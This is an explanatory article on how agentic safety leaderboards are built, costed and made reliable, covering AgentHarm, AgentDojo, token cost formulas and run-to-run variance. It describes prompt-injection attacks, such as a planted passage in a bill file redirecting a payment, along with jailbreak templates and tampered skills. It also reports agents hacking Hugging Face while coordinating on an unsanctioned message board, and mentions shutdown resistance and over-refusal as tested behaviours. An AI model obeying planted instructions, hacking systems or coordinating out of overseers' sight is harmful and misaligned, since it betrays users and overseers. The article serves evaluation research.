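# Cost, run-to-run variance and sparse model coverage in agentic safety leaderboards

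## What an agentic safety leaderboard measures

An agentic safety leaderboard ranks AI models by how safely they behave when they act through software tools, for instance when they send email, move money or run code on a user's behalf. The ranking is based on one or more benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Universities, government institutes and security companies build these benchmarks, and some also maintain public rankings. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), a page from a security vendor, gives models two scores that require different kinds of test. One measures how easily a model produces harmful output when given manipulated prompts, and the other measures how well it holds up in multi-step, autonomous work.

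### From one reply to many actions

In a chat safety test, a model replies to a prompt, and a judge, which is a program or model, decides whether the reply was safe. The first version of AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, works this way. An automatic evaluator grades a single response to a single human prompt for twelve categories of hazard. Only the content of the text can be hazardous in such a test, and MLCommons left out every hazard that appears only in a longer context or through repeated interaction.

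An agent is a language model that acts over several steps by calling tools and reading what they return. The model produces only text, so other code has to recognise when that text requests an action, such as opening a file, then carry out the action and feed the result back to the model for the next step. The prompts, tools and control code around the model are called the scaffold, or harness. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. A leaderboard that lists only model names therefore leaves out part of what its builders tested.

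A rollout is one attempt by one agent at one task, from the first prompt to the end. The agent's actions change its environment, such as by deleting a file or adding a calendar entry, and later steps depend on earlier ones. Testers usually run rollouts in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where actions take effect without reaching anyone's real inbox or bank account. They then judge the agent by what happened in that environment. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends by saying that the flight is booked, and the tester has to check whether the database contains a reservation.

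*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why a model that behaves well in chat may not behave well as an agent. A filter that can block harmful text can't reverse a payment an agent has already made. Harm can also build up over a chain of tool calls, even if no single call looks alarming. And an agent takes in material from many outside sources, some of which an attacker may have written. The survey sorts 40 benchmarks by where the danger comes from. The user asks for something harmful in only four of them. In 13, the danger is in the agent's environment, typically as malicious text in a web page or an email. The other 23 cover interactions among several agents, incentives that reward breaking a rule, or tendencies of the agent itself, such as resisting shutdown.

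Two benchmarks from 2024 have become common, AgentHarm for testing agents against harmful users and AgentDojo for testing them against malicious text. Researchers still use them together. For example, *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested a newly trained agent on both.

### A harmful request

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) covers cases in which the user is the wrongdoer. It has 110 base tasks, ten in each of 11 categories of harm, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task comes in four versions, with full details or with some left out, and with or without a hint about which tool to call first, for a total of 440. The agent has access to 104 synthetic tools, small functions that imitate a search engine, a mail program or a command line and return prepared answers without affecting anything outside the test.

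Suppose the user asks the agent to find a seller of forged identity papers and order a set. An agent that complies calls the search tool, receives a prepared list of sites, opens one, finds a contact address, and writes to it. A person has written a rubric for this task that checks whether the agent called all the necessary tools in the right order, whether the message went to the right address, and whether it asks for the papers. Ordinary code handles every check except the last, for which a language model reads the email and answers pass or fail. Andriushchenko and colleagues limited the language model to such narrow questions because models that grade whole outputs show biases, are poorly calibrated, and can be attacked.

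An agent that passes some of the checks earns partial credit. The harm score is the average over all tasks, and lower is safer. A second language-model judge records whether the agent refused. It reads every message the agent wrote, because some agents call several tools before refusing.

The scaffold in the main experiments was a plain loop that fed each tool result back to the model. The researchers gave the same models the same tasks as a bare request, with a provider option that forces the model to call a tool, and inside a jailbreak template, which is a fixed block of text meant to get around a model's safety training. Each of these is an attack setting, a fixed choice of what the attacker does, how they carry out the attack and how many attempts they get.

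### A planted instruction

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies prompt injection, in which a third party, rather than the user, attacks the agent by hiding instructions in material it reads while working. The attack is possible because a language model receives both the user's wishes and the contents of a web page as text, and has no formal way to separate instructions from data.

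The benchmark has four simulated environments: an office workspace, the team-messaging program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each keeps a state, a record of emails, bookings or transactions that the tools can read and alter. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker has added a passage to the file telling the reader to send money to a different account. The agent may pay only the bill, send money only to the attacker, do both or do neither. When it stops, one piece of code inspects the bank's state to check whether the agent has done the user's task, and another inspects it to check whether the attacker's goal has been met. Debenedetti and colleagues deliberately avoided using a language model as the judge, because an injection strong enough to take over the agent might take over the judge as well.

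The benchmark creates test cases by pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same environment. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, which gives 240 pairs. Slack adds 105 (21 × 5), travel 140 (20 × 7) and banking 144 (16 × 9), for a total of 629 pairs from 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

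Three scores come out. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without any side effect that the attacker wanted. The attack success rate, the figure that most prompt-injection rankings rest on, is the share of attack cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, write it as an average over N cases:

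ASR = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

where y is 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's goal in that case and 0 if it did not. An agent that gave in on 126 of the 629 original pairs would have an attack success rate of about 20%. Its utility under attack need not be 80%, because a rollout in which the agent does neither thing counts towards neither score.

### Telling safety from inability

Muddled rollouts like that one are a problem for any safety ranking. An agent that can't make a bank transfer will never transfer money to a thief, so its low attack success rate will make it look safe. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models in their 2024 panel tended to be easier to attack. They suggest this is because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection had worked.

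Both benchmarks therefore include harmless work. AgentDojo has its user tasks without the attack. AgentHarm has a benign counterpart for every harmful task, on the same topic and with similar steps; for the forged papers it might be a message to a consulate about a lost passport. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking project hosted at Princeton University, ran both halves of AgentHarm once on each of six models from 2024. These are three of the rows from its page *AgentHarm Benchmark*:

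| Model | Harm score | Refused harmful tasks | Harm score when not refusing | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.48% | 80.11% | 37.63% | 27.02% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.64% | 88.07% | 92.02% | 75.39% |
| GPT-4o | 46.62% | 47.16% | 82.63% | 82.71% |

Llama ranks first, with the lowest harm score of the six models, even though it refused less often than Claude. It scored lower than Claude because it completed less of what the user wanted on the requests it accepted. Llama didn't refuse 19.89% of tasks and averaged 37.63% on those, which gives the 7.48% in the table. If it had completed them as thoroughly as Claude did, its harm score would have been about 18% and it would have ranked fourth. Llama's score of only 27% on benign tasks, which it had no reason to refuse, also suggests that it had trouble completing tasks.

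Harmless tasks are also needed to detect agents that refuse too much. An agent that refuses every task gets a perfect harm score but is useless. Wang and colleagues guarded against this in training by rewarding their agent separately for staying safe and for finishing the legitimate part of a task, so that refusing everything could not earn the full reward.

A low harm score is hard to interpret without a benign score, and many benchmarks don't report one. Li and colleagues classify 24 of 40 benchmarks as measuring only safety. That count is probably somewhat too high, because it includes AgentHarm, which has a benign set.

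### The leaderboard as a grid

A run is one pass of an agent through every task of a benchmark, so it contains one rollout per task. A leaderboard collects runs from many agents and can be pictured as a grid. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes its leaderboard along three dimensions: models, scaffolds and benchmarks. It reports 21,730 rollouts with 9 models on 9 benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service, none of which is a safety benchmark. A safety leaderboard adds a fourth dimension, the attack setting. Each combination of model, scaffold, benchmark and attack setting is a cell, which can hold several runs.

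Sakib and colleagues, for example, tested 13 models in the four AgentDojo environments, which makes 52 combinations. For each combination, they tested the same attack text in two places, a tool's output and the tool's description. If each environment counts as a benchmark and each placement as an attack setting, the grid has 104 cells. They used one scaffold throughout, and adding a second would have doubled the grid to 208 cells.

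A leaderboard needs many more rollouts than it has cells, because each cell covers every task in a benchmark and may be run several times. For example, 10 models, one scaffold, one benchmark of 200 tasks and 4 attack settings make 40 cells, and running each cell once takes 8,000 rollouts. Five runs per cell take 40,000. If the benchmark also has 200 benign counterparts, which need no attack settings, running those five times on each model adds another 10,000.

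Coverage is the share of a grid's cells that its builders have run, and few builders run them all. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed the non-safety benchmarks in a later, larger version of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They describe agent leaderboards in general as sparse and unbalanced. For CORE-Bench Hard, a set of tasks about reproducing published research, their data contain 56 of the 102 possible pairs of 34 models and 3 scaffolds. (They count one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.) Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* page uses a finer grid, with a cell for each model and test item rather than for each model and benchmark. It covers 29 models and 1,081 items, and 74% of the cells are filled, which leaves about 8,000 results missing.

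### Dividing a fixed budget

An agent's score can change when the same run is repeated, so leaderboard builders want to repeat each run many times as well as test many models. Rollouts are expensive, so they can seldom afford both. Each row below uses 40,000 rollouts.

| Models | Attack settings | Tasks | Runs | What the builder gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 200 | 5 | Most of the models that readers may ask about |
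| 50 | 4 | 200 | 1 | Any direct measure of how much scores change on repetition |
| 20 | 1 | 200 | 10 | Every attack but one |
| 40 | 4 | 50 | 5 | Three quarters of the tasks |

These losses have different effects. Dropping a model does not change the scores of the others, but the leaderboard cannot help someone choose between a listed model and an unlisted one. Dropping runs makes the order less certain, since two models with similar scores may owe their positions to luck. Dropping tasks does too, and adds the risk that the remaining tasks happen to suit a particular model. Dropping attack settings is the most misleading cut, because the remaining scores may be very precise and still cover only an attack that no competent adversary would choose. More data of one kind cannot make up for a shortage of another. Ten more runs under the same attack do not show how a model would fare under a different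 one, nor does adding a fifth attack setting show whether the first four scores are repeatable.

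## Estimating what one evaluation costs

The 40,000 rollouts in that budget could cost anywhere from a few hundred dollars to about $800,000, depending on how long each rollout runs and which models the builder tests. A short formula gives an estimate before anyone commits to a grid:

Cost = R × (I × a + O × b + H × m + J) + E

R is the number of rollouts. Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or part of a longer one. I is the number of input tokens the model reads in an average rollout, at price a each, and O is the number of output tokens it writes, at price b each. H is the number of hours the sandbox runs, and m is its hourly price. J is the cost of judging one rollout. E is the cost of the engineering work, which the builder has to do regardless of the number of rollouts.

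In a long rollout the input tokens are usually the largest item, and they are easy to underestimate.

### Why long rollouts cost so much

A model has no memory between calls, so at each step the scaffold sends it the whole history so far: the instructions, the tool descriptions, everything the model has written and everything the tools have returned. The model therefore processes the first tool result at step 2 and again at every later step, and the provider charges for it each time.

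Suppose a rollout starts with S tokens of instructions and each step adds d new tokens. The model reads S tokens at step 1, S + d at step 2, S + 2d at step 3, and so on. Over n steps this comes to:

I = n × S + d × n × (n − 1) / 2

The tokens used to reread the starting text grow in proportion to the number of steps. The tokens used to reread the history grow roughly with the square of that number, because each extra step adds another reading and makes every later reading longer. With a 3,000-token start and 1,500 new tokens per step, a 40-step rollout needs 40 × 3,000 = 120,000 tokens for the starting text and 1,500 × 780 = 1,170,000 for the history. The total of 1.29 million is about 20 times the length of the finished transcript, which is 63,000 tokens.

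The table shows what this example would cost if the model writes 300 of the 1,500 new tokens at each step and the tools return the rest. It uses the same prices as Kapoor and Stroebl, dated 24 September 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10, and Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 and $75. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so anyone planning a sweep should use current prices.

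| Steps | Input tokens | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | $0.0004 | $0.007 | $0.07 |
| 10 | 97,500 | $0.01 | $0.15 | $1.69 |
| 40 | 1,290,000 | $0.13 | $1.73 | $20.25 |
| 80 | 4,980,000 | $0.51 | $6.47 | $76.50 |

The first row is close to a chat test, with one prompt and one reply. With GPT-5, a 40-step rollout costs about 250 times as much. Doubling the steps to 80 nearly quadruples the cost.

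Real rollouts can be longer than the 40-step example. In MLE-bench, a capability benchmark from OpenAI, agents enter 75 machine-learning competitions. According to Hugging Face's article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one run with OpenAI's o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens, an average of 1.7 million per competition.

Because the formula squares the number of steps, a builder who knows only the average number will set the budget too low. For example, if nine rollouts of the kind in the table last 10 steps and one lasts 80 because the agent got stuck in a loop, the average is 17 steps, for which the formula gives 255,000 input tokens. The true average is about 586,000 tokens, and the long rollout accounts for 85% of the total. It is safer to run a small pilot, record the tokens each rollout uses and average those. Limiting the number of steps also caps the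 cost of any one rollout.

Token counts are worth keeping even after the dollar cost is known. Kapoor and Stroebl note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, so a cost in dollars goes out of date quickly, whereas anyone can recalculate the cost from token counts at current prices. One weakness of token counts is that providers count tokens differently.

### What prompt caching changes

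Most of what a model reads at each step is the same as what it read at the previous step. With prompt caching, the provider saves the results of processing the start of a request. If the next request starts with the same text, the provider reuses the saved results and charges less for those tokens.

In the 40-step example, only 61,500 of the 1.29 million input tokens are new to the model, and the other 95% are repeats. If a repeated token costs a tenth of the normal price, the input bill falls by 86%, to the equivalent of about 184,000 full-price tokens. The saving would be 75% for a 10-step rollout and zero for a single reply. Part of the discounted bill still grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the example from 40 steps to 80 multiplies that bill by about 3.3.

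The discount depends on the provider, and some charge extra for storing the text. The stored text also expires, so the builder can lose the discount if a tool is slow. If the scaffold puts the current time at the top of every request, or replaces old steps with a summary, the text no longer matches what the provider stored, and the provider charges full price for everything after the change.

Cost figures from different sources may not be comparable. Hugging Face reports a cost of $2,829 before caching for one run of GAIA, a capability benchmark of questions that require web research.

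### What large sweeps have cost

The most detailed public cost records come from capability benchmarks, which measure whether agents can do a job, not whether they do it safely. Kapoor and Stroebl spent about $40,000 on the 21,730 rollouts of their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) in 2025, or $1.84 per rollout. Their logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per rollout, roughly what the formula gives for an 11-step rollout. The leaderboard had grown to 26,597 rollouts by April 2026, according to Hugging Face.

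The two totals are somewhat inconsistent. Dividing $40,000 by 2.5 billion tokens gives $16 per million tokens, which is more than the input price of Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model in the sweep. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, which may partly explain the high average. The token total may also leave out some text that providers charged for. The dollar figure is probably safer for planning.

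The average cost of running one agent on one benchmark ranged from $13 for ScienceAgentBench to over $450 for Online Mind2Web, and Kapoor and Stroebl left out one especially expensive combination. The costs of individual runs varied far more than the averages. Hugging Face collected the lowest and highest costs from the live leaderboard in April 2026. The table shows them for four benchmarks, along with the cost per task, calculated from the most expensive run.

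| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Cheapest run | Most expensive run | Per task, most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis | 102 | $0.19 | $77 | $0.75 |
| Online Mind2Web | Using websites | 300 | $5 | $1,610 | $5.37 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing research | 45 | $2 | $510 | $11.33 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing software | 50 | $4 | $1,600 | $32.00 |

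The number of tasks is a poor guide to the price of an evaluation. SWE-bench Verified Mini has a sixth as many tasks as Online Mind2Web, but their most expensive runs cost about the same. On each of the four benchmarks, the most expensive run cost at least 250 times as much as the cheapest. Token prices account for much of that difference, since Claude Opus 4.1 costs 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The number of steps and the scaffold account for much of the rest. Some of the lowest figures may also come from agents that crashed or stopped early, which is a reason to read the logs of any unusually inexpensive run.

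On Online Mind2Web, an agent that combined GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171. An agent that combined Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577, nine times as much, and was two percentage points less accurate. Kapoor and Stroebl give this as an example of how much scaffolds matter, but the agents also used different models with different token prices, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. Exgentic, another project that compares agents, spent $22,000 running different agent configurations on identical tasks and found a 33-fold spread in cost. Hugging Face takes this as evidence that the scaffold is one of the main factors in cost.

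HAL's general-purpose scaffold cost less than the specialised ones in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. A model may be scored as safe only because it can't complete a harmful task, so a cheaper scaffold could make every model on a safety leaderboard look safer than it would with better tools.

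Reasoning effort also affects the cost. This setting controls how much a model works through a problem in writing before it acts, and the provider charges for that writing as output. Kapoor and Stroebl compared higher and lower effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and in 21 of them the higher setting did not improve accuracy. These results are about accuracy, so a builder who wants to know whether higher effort makes an agent safer has to pay to run both settings.

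These prices are for a single run. R multiplies everything inside the brackets, so the cost rises in direct proportion to the number of runs. Hugging Face estimates that running each of HAL's cells eight times would raise the total from $40,000 to about $320,000.

### Judging and sandbox time

A judge made of ordinary code, like the one in AgentDojo, costs almost nothing to run, but a language model judge adds its own token charges. In the 40-step example, a judge that reads the finished transcript once takes in 63,000 tokens, about 5% of what the agent read. If it reads the whole transcript separately for each of ten questions, it takes in 630,000 tokens, almost half as much as the agent. The judge's share is larger for short rollouts, because the agent rereads less of its own history.

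The choice of judge can affect cost more than the choice of agent. In PaperBench, another capability benchmark, agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and the judge marks them against 8,316 criteria. Hugging Face puts the agent's token bill at about $400 per paper with OpenAI's o1. Grading a paper costs $66 with the smaller o3-mini but would cost about $830 with o1, roughly twice the agent's bill. A safety leaderboard with a long rubric could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Before choosing a judge, its builder can estimate J from the length of a typical transcript and the number of times the judge will read it.

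Sandbox time costs little unless the task needs special hardware. Each MLE-bench competition uses a GPU for 24 hours because the agent has to train models. One run through all 75 competitions takes 1,800 GPU-hours. At Hugging Face's price of $1.50 an hour, that costs $2,700, about half of the roughly $5,500 total for a run with o1-preview. A PaperBench attempt uses the same kind of GPU for 12 hours, which adds only $18 to a token bill of $400.

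### Engineering work

The last term in the formula, E, is hard to estimate, and published costs usually omit it. Kapoor and Stroebl report that before they built their shared software, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. With the software, setup takes hours. Benchmarks often come without a standard program for running them, and each has its own data format and scoring rules. Many also depend on fixed versions of other software that conflict with what the agent needs, so HAL keeps the benchmark and the agent in separate environments.

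The setup cost per rollout depends on the size of the sweep. If setup takes a week of an engineer's time, at $4,000, then evaluating one model on 200 tasks adds $20 to each rollout, probably far more than the tokens cost. Over 40,000 rollouts, the same week adds 10 cents to each. On cost alone, this favours running many models on a few benchmarks over running a few models on many benchmarks.

A large sweep also has to run in parallel. If each rollout takes ten minutes, running 8,000 one after another would take about 56 days, and a provider may release a new model in that time. On 200 virtual machines, which are isolated computers rented by the hour from a cloud company, the same work takes under seven hours. The token bill and total machine time stay the same, but somebody has to write the software that starts the machines, hands out the tasks, collects the results and shuts everything down.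 Kapoor and Stroebl built theirs from scratch to manage hundreds of machines and describe it as a significant engineering project. Their software can also run tasks on a developer's own computer, for quick trials, or in containers, a lighter form of isolation in which programs share one machine.

Running evaluations in parallel also makes HAL's records of how long agents took unreliable. Providers limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time, and an agent that hits the limit has to wait.

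Some of E comes after the first rollout, because every new model can break something. When OpenAI removed one setting from its interface for o3 and o4-mini, several of HAL's scaffolds stopped working. When GPT-5 was released, the software that connects HAL to different providers could not yet handle the model's reasoning settings. Kapoor and Stroebl also found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, and that resellers of model access may supply a version with lower numerical precision under the same name. A builder who repeats a test a month later may therefore be testing a different model, and care with the benchmark would not reveal the change.

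Faults like these are more dangerous for a safety leaderboard than for a capability one. Kapoor and Stroebl warn that scaffolds can fail silently and make an agent look less capable than it is. On three of HAL's benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle in their environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. Such a fault lowers a capability score, which is likely to prompt someone to investigate, but it can improve a safety score, so the builder has less reason to look. Including harmless tasks helps to catch these faults, and the time spent reading their logs belongs in E.

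The budget should also allow for runs that are later discarded. HAL's team tested agents with a scaffold from the official repository of TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark. After spending a significant amount on the runs, they found that the scaffold's worked examples included real test items, and they had to drop it from the analysis.

### Why safety tests can be cheaper

Several of these costs shrink or disappear in common safety benchmarks. AgentHarm and AgentDojo use simulated tools that can run on the same computer as the scaffold, so neither needs a virtual machine for each rollout.

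Refusals save more money, because an agent that turns down a harmful request in its first reply reads the starting text only once and uses no tools. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful tasks immediately and takes 10 steps on each of the others. At the GPT-5 prices above, the average harmful task costs about 3.6 cents, while a benign task of 10 steps costs 15 cents, about four times as much. HAL's AgentHarm page shows a similar ratio for one model, which cost $17.42 to run on the harmful tasks and $70.10 on the benign ones.

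A rollout then costs more when the model complies than when it refuses, so a model that refuses nearly everything is cheap to test. The saving is smaller for some agents because they call several tools before they refuse. An attack that gets past a model's refusals raises the cost of the same tasks, so a pilot that uses only plain requests to a cautious model will greatly underestimate the cost. The pilot should include the attack most likely to succeed and at least one model likely to comply with it.

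Prompt-injection tests benefit less, because a safe rollout can be as long as an unsafe one. The user's request is legitimate, so an agent that ignores the planted instruction continues until it has finished the user's work.

We can use these figures to estimate the cost of the previous section's grid of 10 models, 4 attack settings, 200 tasks and 5 runs, assuming simulated tools, a judge written in ordinary code, 10 steps per rollout and no caching. Nine models at GPT-5's prices would cost about $5,500 in total. A tenth at Claude Opus 4.1's prices would cost about $6,750, more than the other nine together. The 10,000 benign rollouts would add another quarter if they are the same length, bringing the total to about $15,300. If many of the harmful rollouts end in early refusals, the benign rollouts could easily cost more than the harmful ones.

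At 40 steps per rollout, the same 50,000 rollouts would cost about $180,000, again before any caching discount. A safety benchmark built on long, realistic work can therefore cost as much as any capability benchmark in HAL, and AgentHarm's low prices are a poor guide to what such a benchmark would cost.

The builder may not pay the full cost in cash. Kapoor and Stroebl, for example, received credits from OpenAI for testing its models. Such credits make a larger leaderboard possible, but they also make some companies' models cheaper to include than others, and that can influence which cells get filled.

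### What an incident investigation costs

The work becomes much more expensive when nobody knows in advance what the judge should look for. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face over several days, coordinating on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that the researchers used an estimated $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. That is ten times the cost of the HAL sweep, and it excludes salaries.

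This sum should not go into an estimate for a leaderboard because it paid for an investigation of one incident. The agents had already acted before the investigators arrived, so nearly all of the spending falls under the judging part of the formula. A leaderboard's judge checks every rollout for the same few things, such as whether the money moved or the agent refused. Investigators have to work out what to look for, and may go back to the same logs with each new question. According to Perrigo, the researchers also warned that relying on AI for this work could weaken the investigation.

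A leaderboard builder may also want to search the logs for behaviour that the scoring rules don't cover. Kapoor and Stroebl used language models to search 1,634 of HAL's transcripts for shortcuts, broken instructions and faulty tools, a sample equal to about 8% of the rollouts in the sweep. The ordinary judging cost J does not include this kind of search, so running it on every rollout needs a separate cost estimate.

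## Measuring how much scores change between runs

Repeating a run is worth the cost only if the score changes between runs. The usual measure of this change is the standard deviation of the run scores, which is roughly how far one run's score typically falls from the average of many. Some papers instead report the gap between the highest and lowest scores. That gap tends to widen with more runs, so a gap from three runs is not comparable with a gap from ten.

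Repeating a run with the same set-up measures how much scores scatter around their average, but not how much a different set-up would shift that average. A builder can therefore get very steady scores that other teams can't reproduce, because a slightly different set-up moves their scores by several points.

### Where the variation comes from

At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to these probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token.

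Repeated runs can differ even at temperature 0, which should in principle make them identical. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, point to rounding, parallel computation, differences between chips, and batching. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a computer keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding the two 0.4s together first gives 1,001. A provider processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order of additions inside the model. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, so an agent's output can depend on how busy the provider is.

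The sandbox adds variation that chat tests don't have. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a capability benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Engineers at Anthropic noticed that their scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure crashes, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Their system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the resources recommended for the task, while the leaderboard's sandbox tolerated short overruns. They then ran one Claude model, with the same scaffold and tasks, under six resource settings from that strict limit to no limit.

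Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. Between the strict limit and three times the resources, the success rate barely changed, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit then raised the success rate by almost four points, although errors fell by only 1.6 points, because agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. The total gain over the strict limit was six points. On one statistics task, some models first install a large set of data-science libraries and run out of memory before writing any code, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A memory limit can therefore favour one model over another. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix faults in real software. Giving them five times the memory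 raised scores by 1.54 points.

Ten runs under the strict limit would not have revealed any of this, because the limit would have put all ten at the same disadvantage. On a safety benchmark, a container that stops early can also make an attack look unsuccessful.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later followed Anthropic's method when they set the limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. An earlier update from Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks. Pass rates rose most on tasks that agents had been failing because of mismatched resources, faulty specifications, or drift in the task's environment. Some tasks may not run at all. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble. A score of 70% on those 477 problems would fall to 66.8% on the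 full 500 if the agent would have failed all 23 missing problems.

In some benchmarks, another language model plays the user. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, gives this model a goal and a neutral or mildly rude temperament. The simulated user's replies differ between runs, so repeated runs measure the combined variation of both models. A safety test in which a model plays a persistent wrongdoer would have the same problem.

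Ordinary code gives the same verdict whenever it checks the same files, but a language-model judge may not, and two different judge models can disagree often. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the same pairs of transcripts, with one transcript from each model. The judges picked different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5% each preferred the agent from the other's. Both judges favoured the GPT-5.5 agent on average, so the choice of judge mattered mainly in close cases.

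Disagreement is lower when the judge has something definite to look for. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 155 cases in which an attacker has tampered with a skill, a reusable package of instructions and files that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Code written for each case decides whether the attack succeeded. As a check, GPT-5.5 judged the transcripts of three agents without seeing the code's verdicts. The two methods disagreed on 9 to 11 of the 155 cases for each agent, but the disagreements largely cancelled out, so no agent's total changed by more than three cases.

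Providers can also change what runs behind a model's name, as Kapoor and Stroebl found while building HAL. Podivilov and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 averaged 67.3 out of 100 on their own machines, with a standard deviation of 0.9 over five runs. With the same scaffold, it scored 60.6 through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to various providers. The gap is about seven standard deviations, so it is very unlikely to be run-to-run variation. The OpenRouter version passed more of the coded checks (80.6% against 72.5%) even though the judge rated its work lower, so it wasn't simply a weaker copy.

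Another model, Kimi K2.6, came last in their ranking with a score of 28.1. According to the written reviews, much of the low score came from a fault in how OpenRouter parsed the model's tool calls. On a safety benchmark, the same fault could have put Kimi near the top. Jin and colleagues describe a related case in which the provider's filter stopped a GPT-5.5 rollout for possible cybersecurity risk, and the benchmark recorded no successful attack. If the provider relaxed that filter, the score could get worse even if the model stayed the same.

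Which of these causes show up in a set of repeated results depends on what the builder repeats:

| What the builder repeats | What stays fixed | What the differences include |
|---|---|---|
| Judging of saved transcripts | The rollouts | The judge |
| Whole runs, one after another | Starting environment, provider, resource limits | The judge, token sampling, hardware and batching, the simulated user |
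| Whole runs with a new environment each time | Provider, resource limits | All of these, plus the environment |
| Whole runs on different days or through different providers | Tasks and scaffold | All of these, plus traffic and changes behind the model's name |

Judging saved transcripts again is cheap because the builder pays only the judging cost, J. Spreading runs over several days costs no more than doing them all on one day, and it captures more of the variation another team would see. Engineers at Anthropic recommend this because they have seen pass rates change with the time of day. They suspect this happens because response times vary with traffic, but they have not measured the effect.

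### Sixty thousand coding rollouts

The largest of these repetition experiments used a capability benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software, where automated tests check whether the agent has fixed each fault. They used three models with downloadable weights: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, at both its recommended temperature and 0. They ran each of the 12 resulting configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 rollouts, 1.88 million tool calls and 25.58 billion tokens.

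The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved over ten runs, followed by the standard deviation in percentage points.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
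| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

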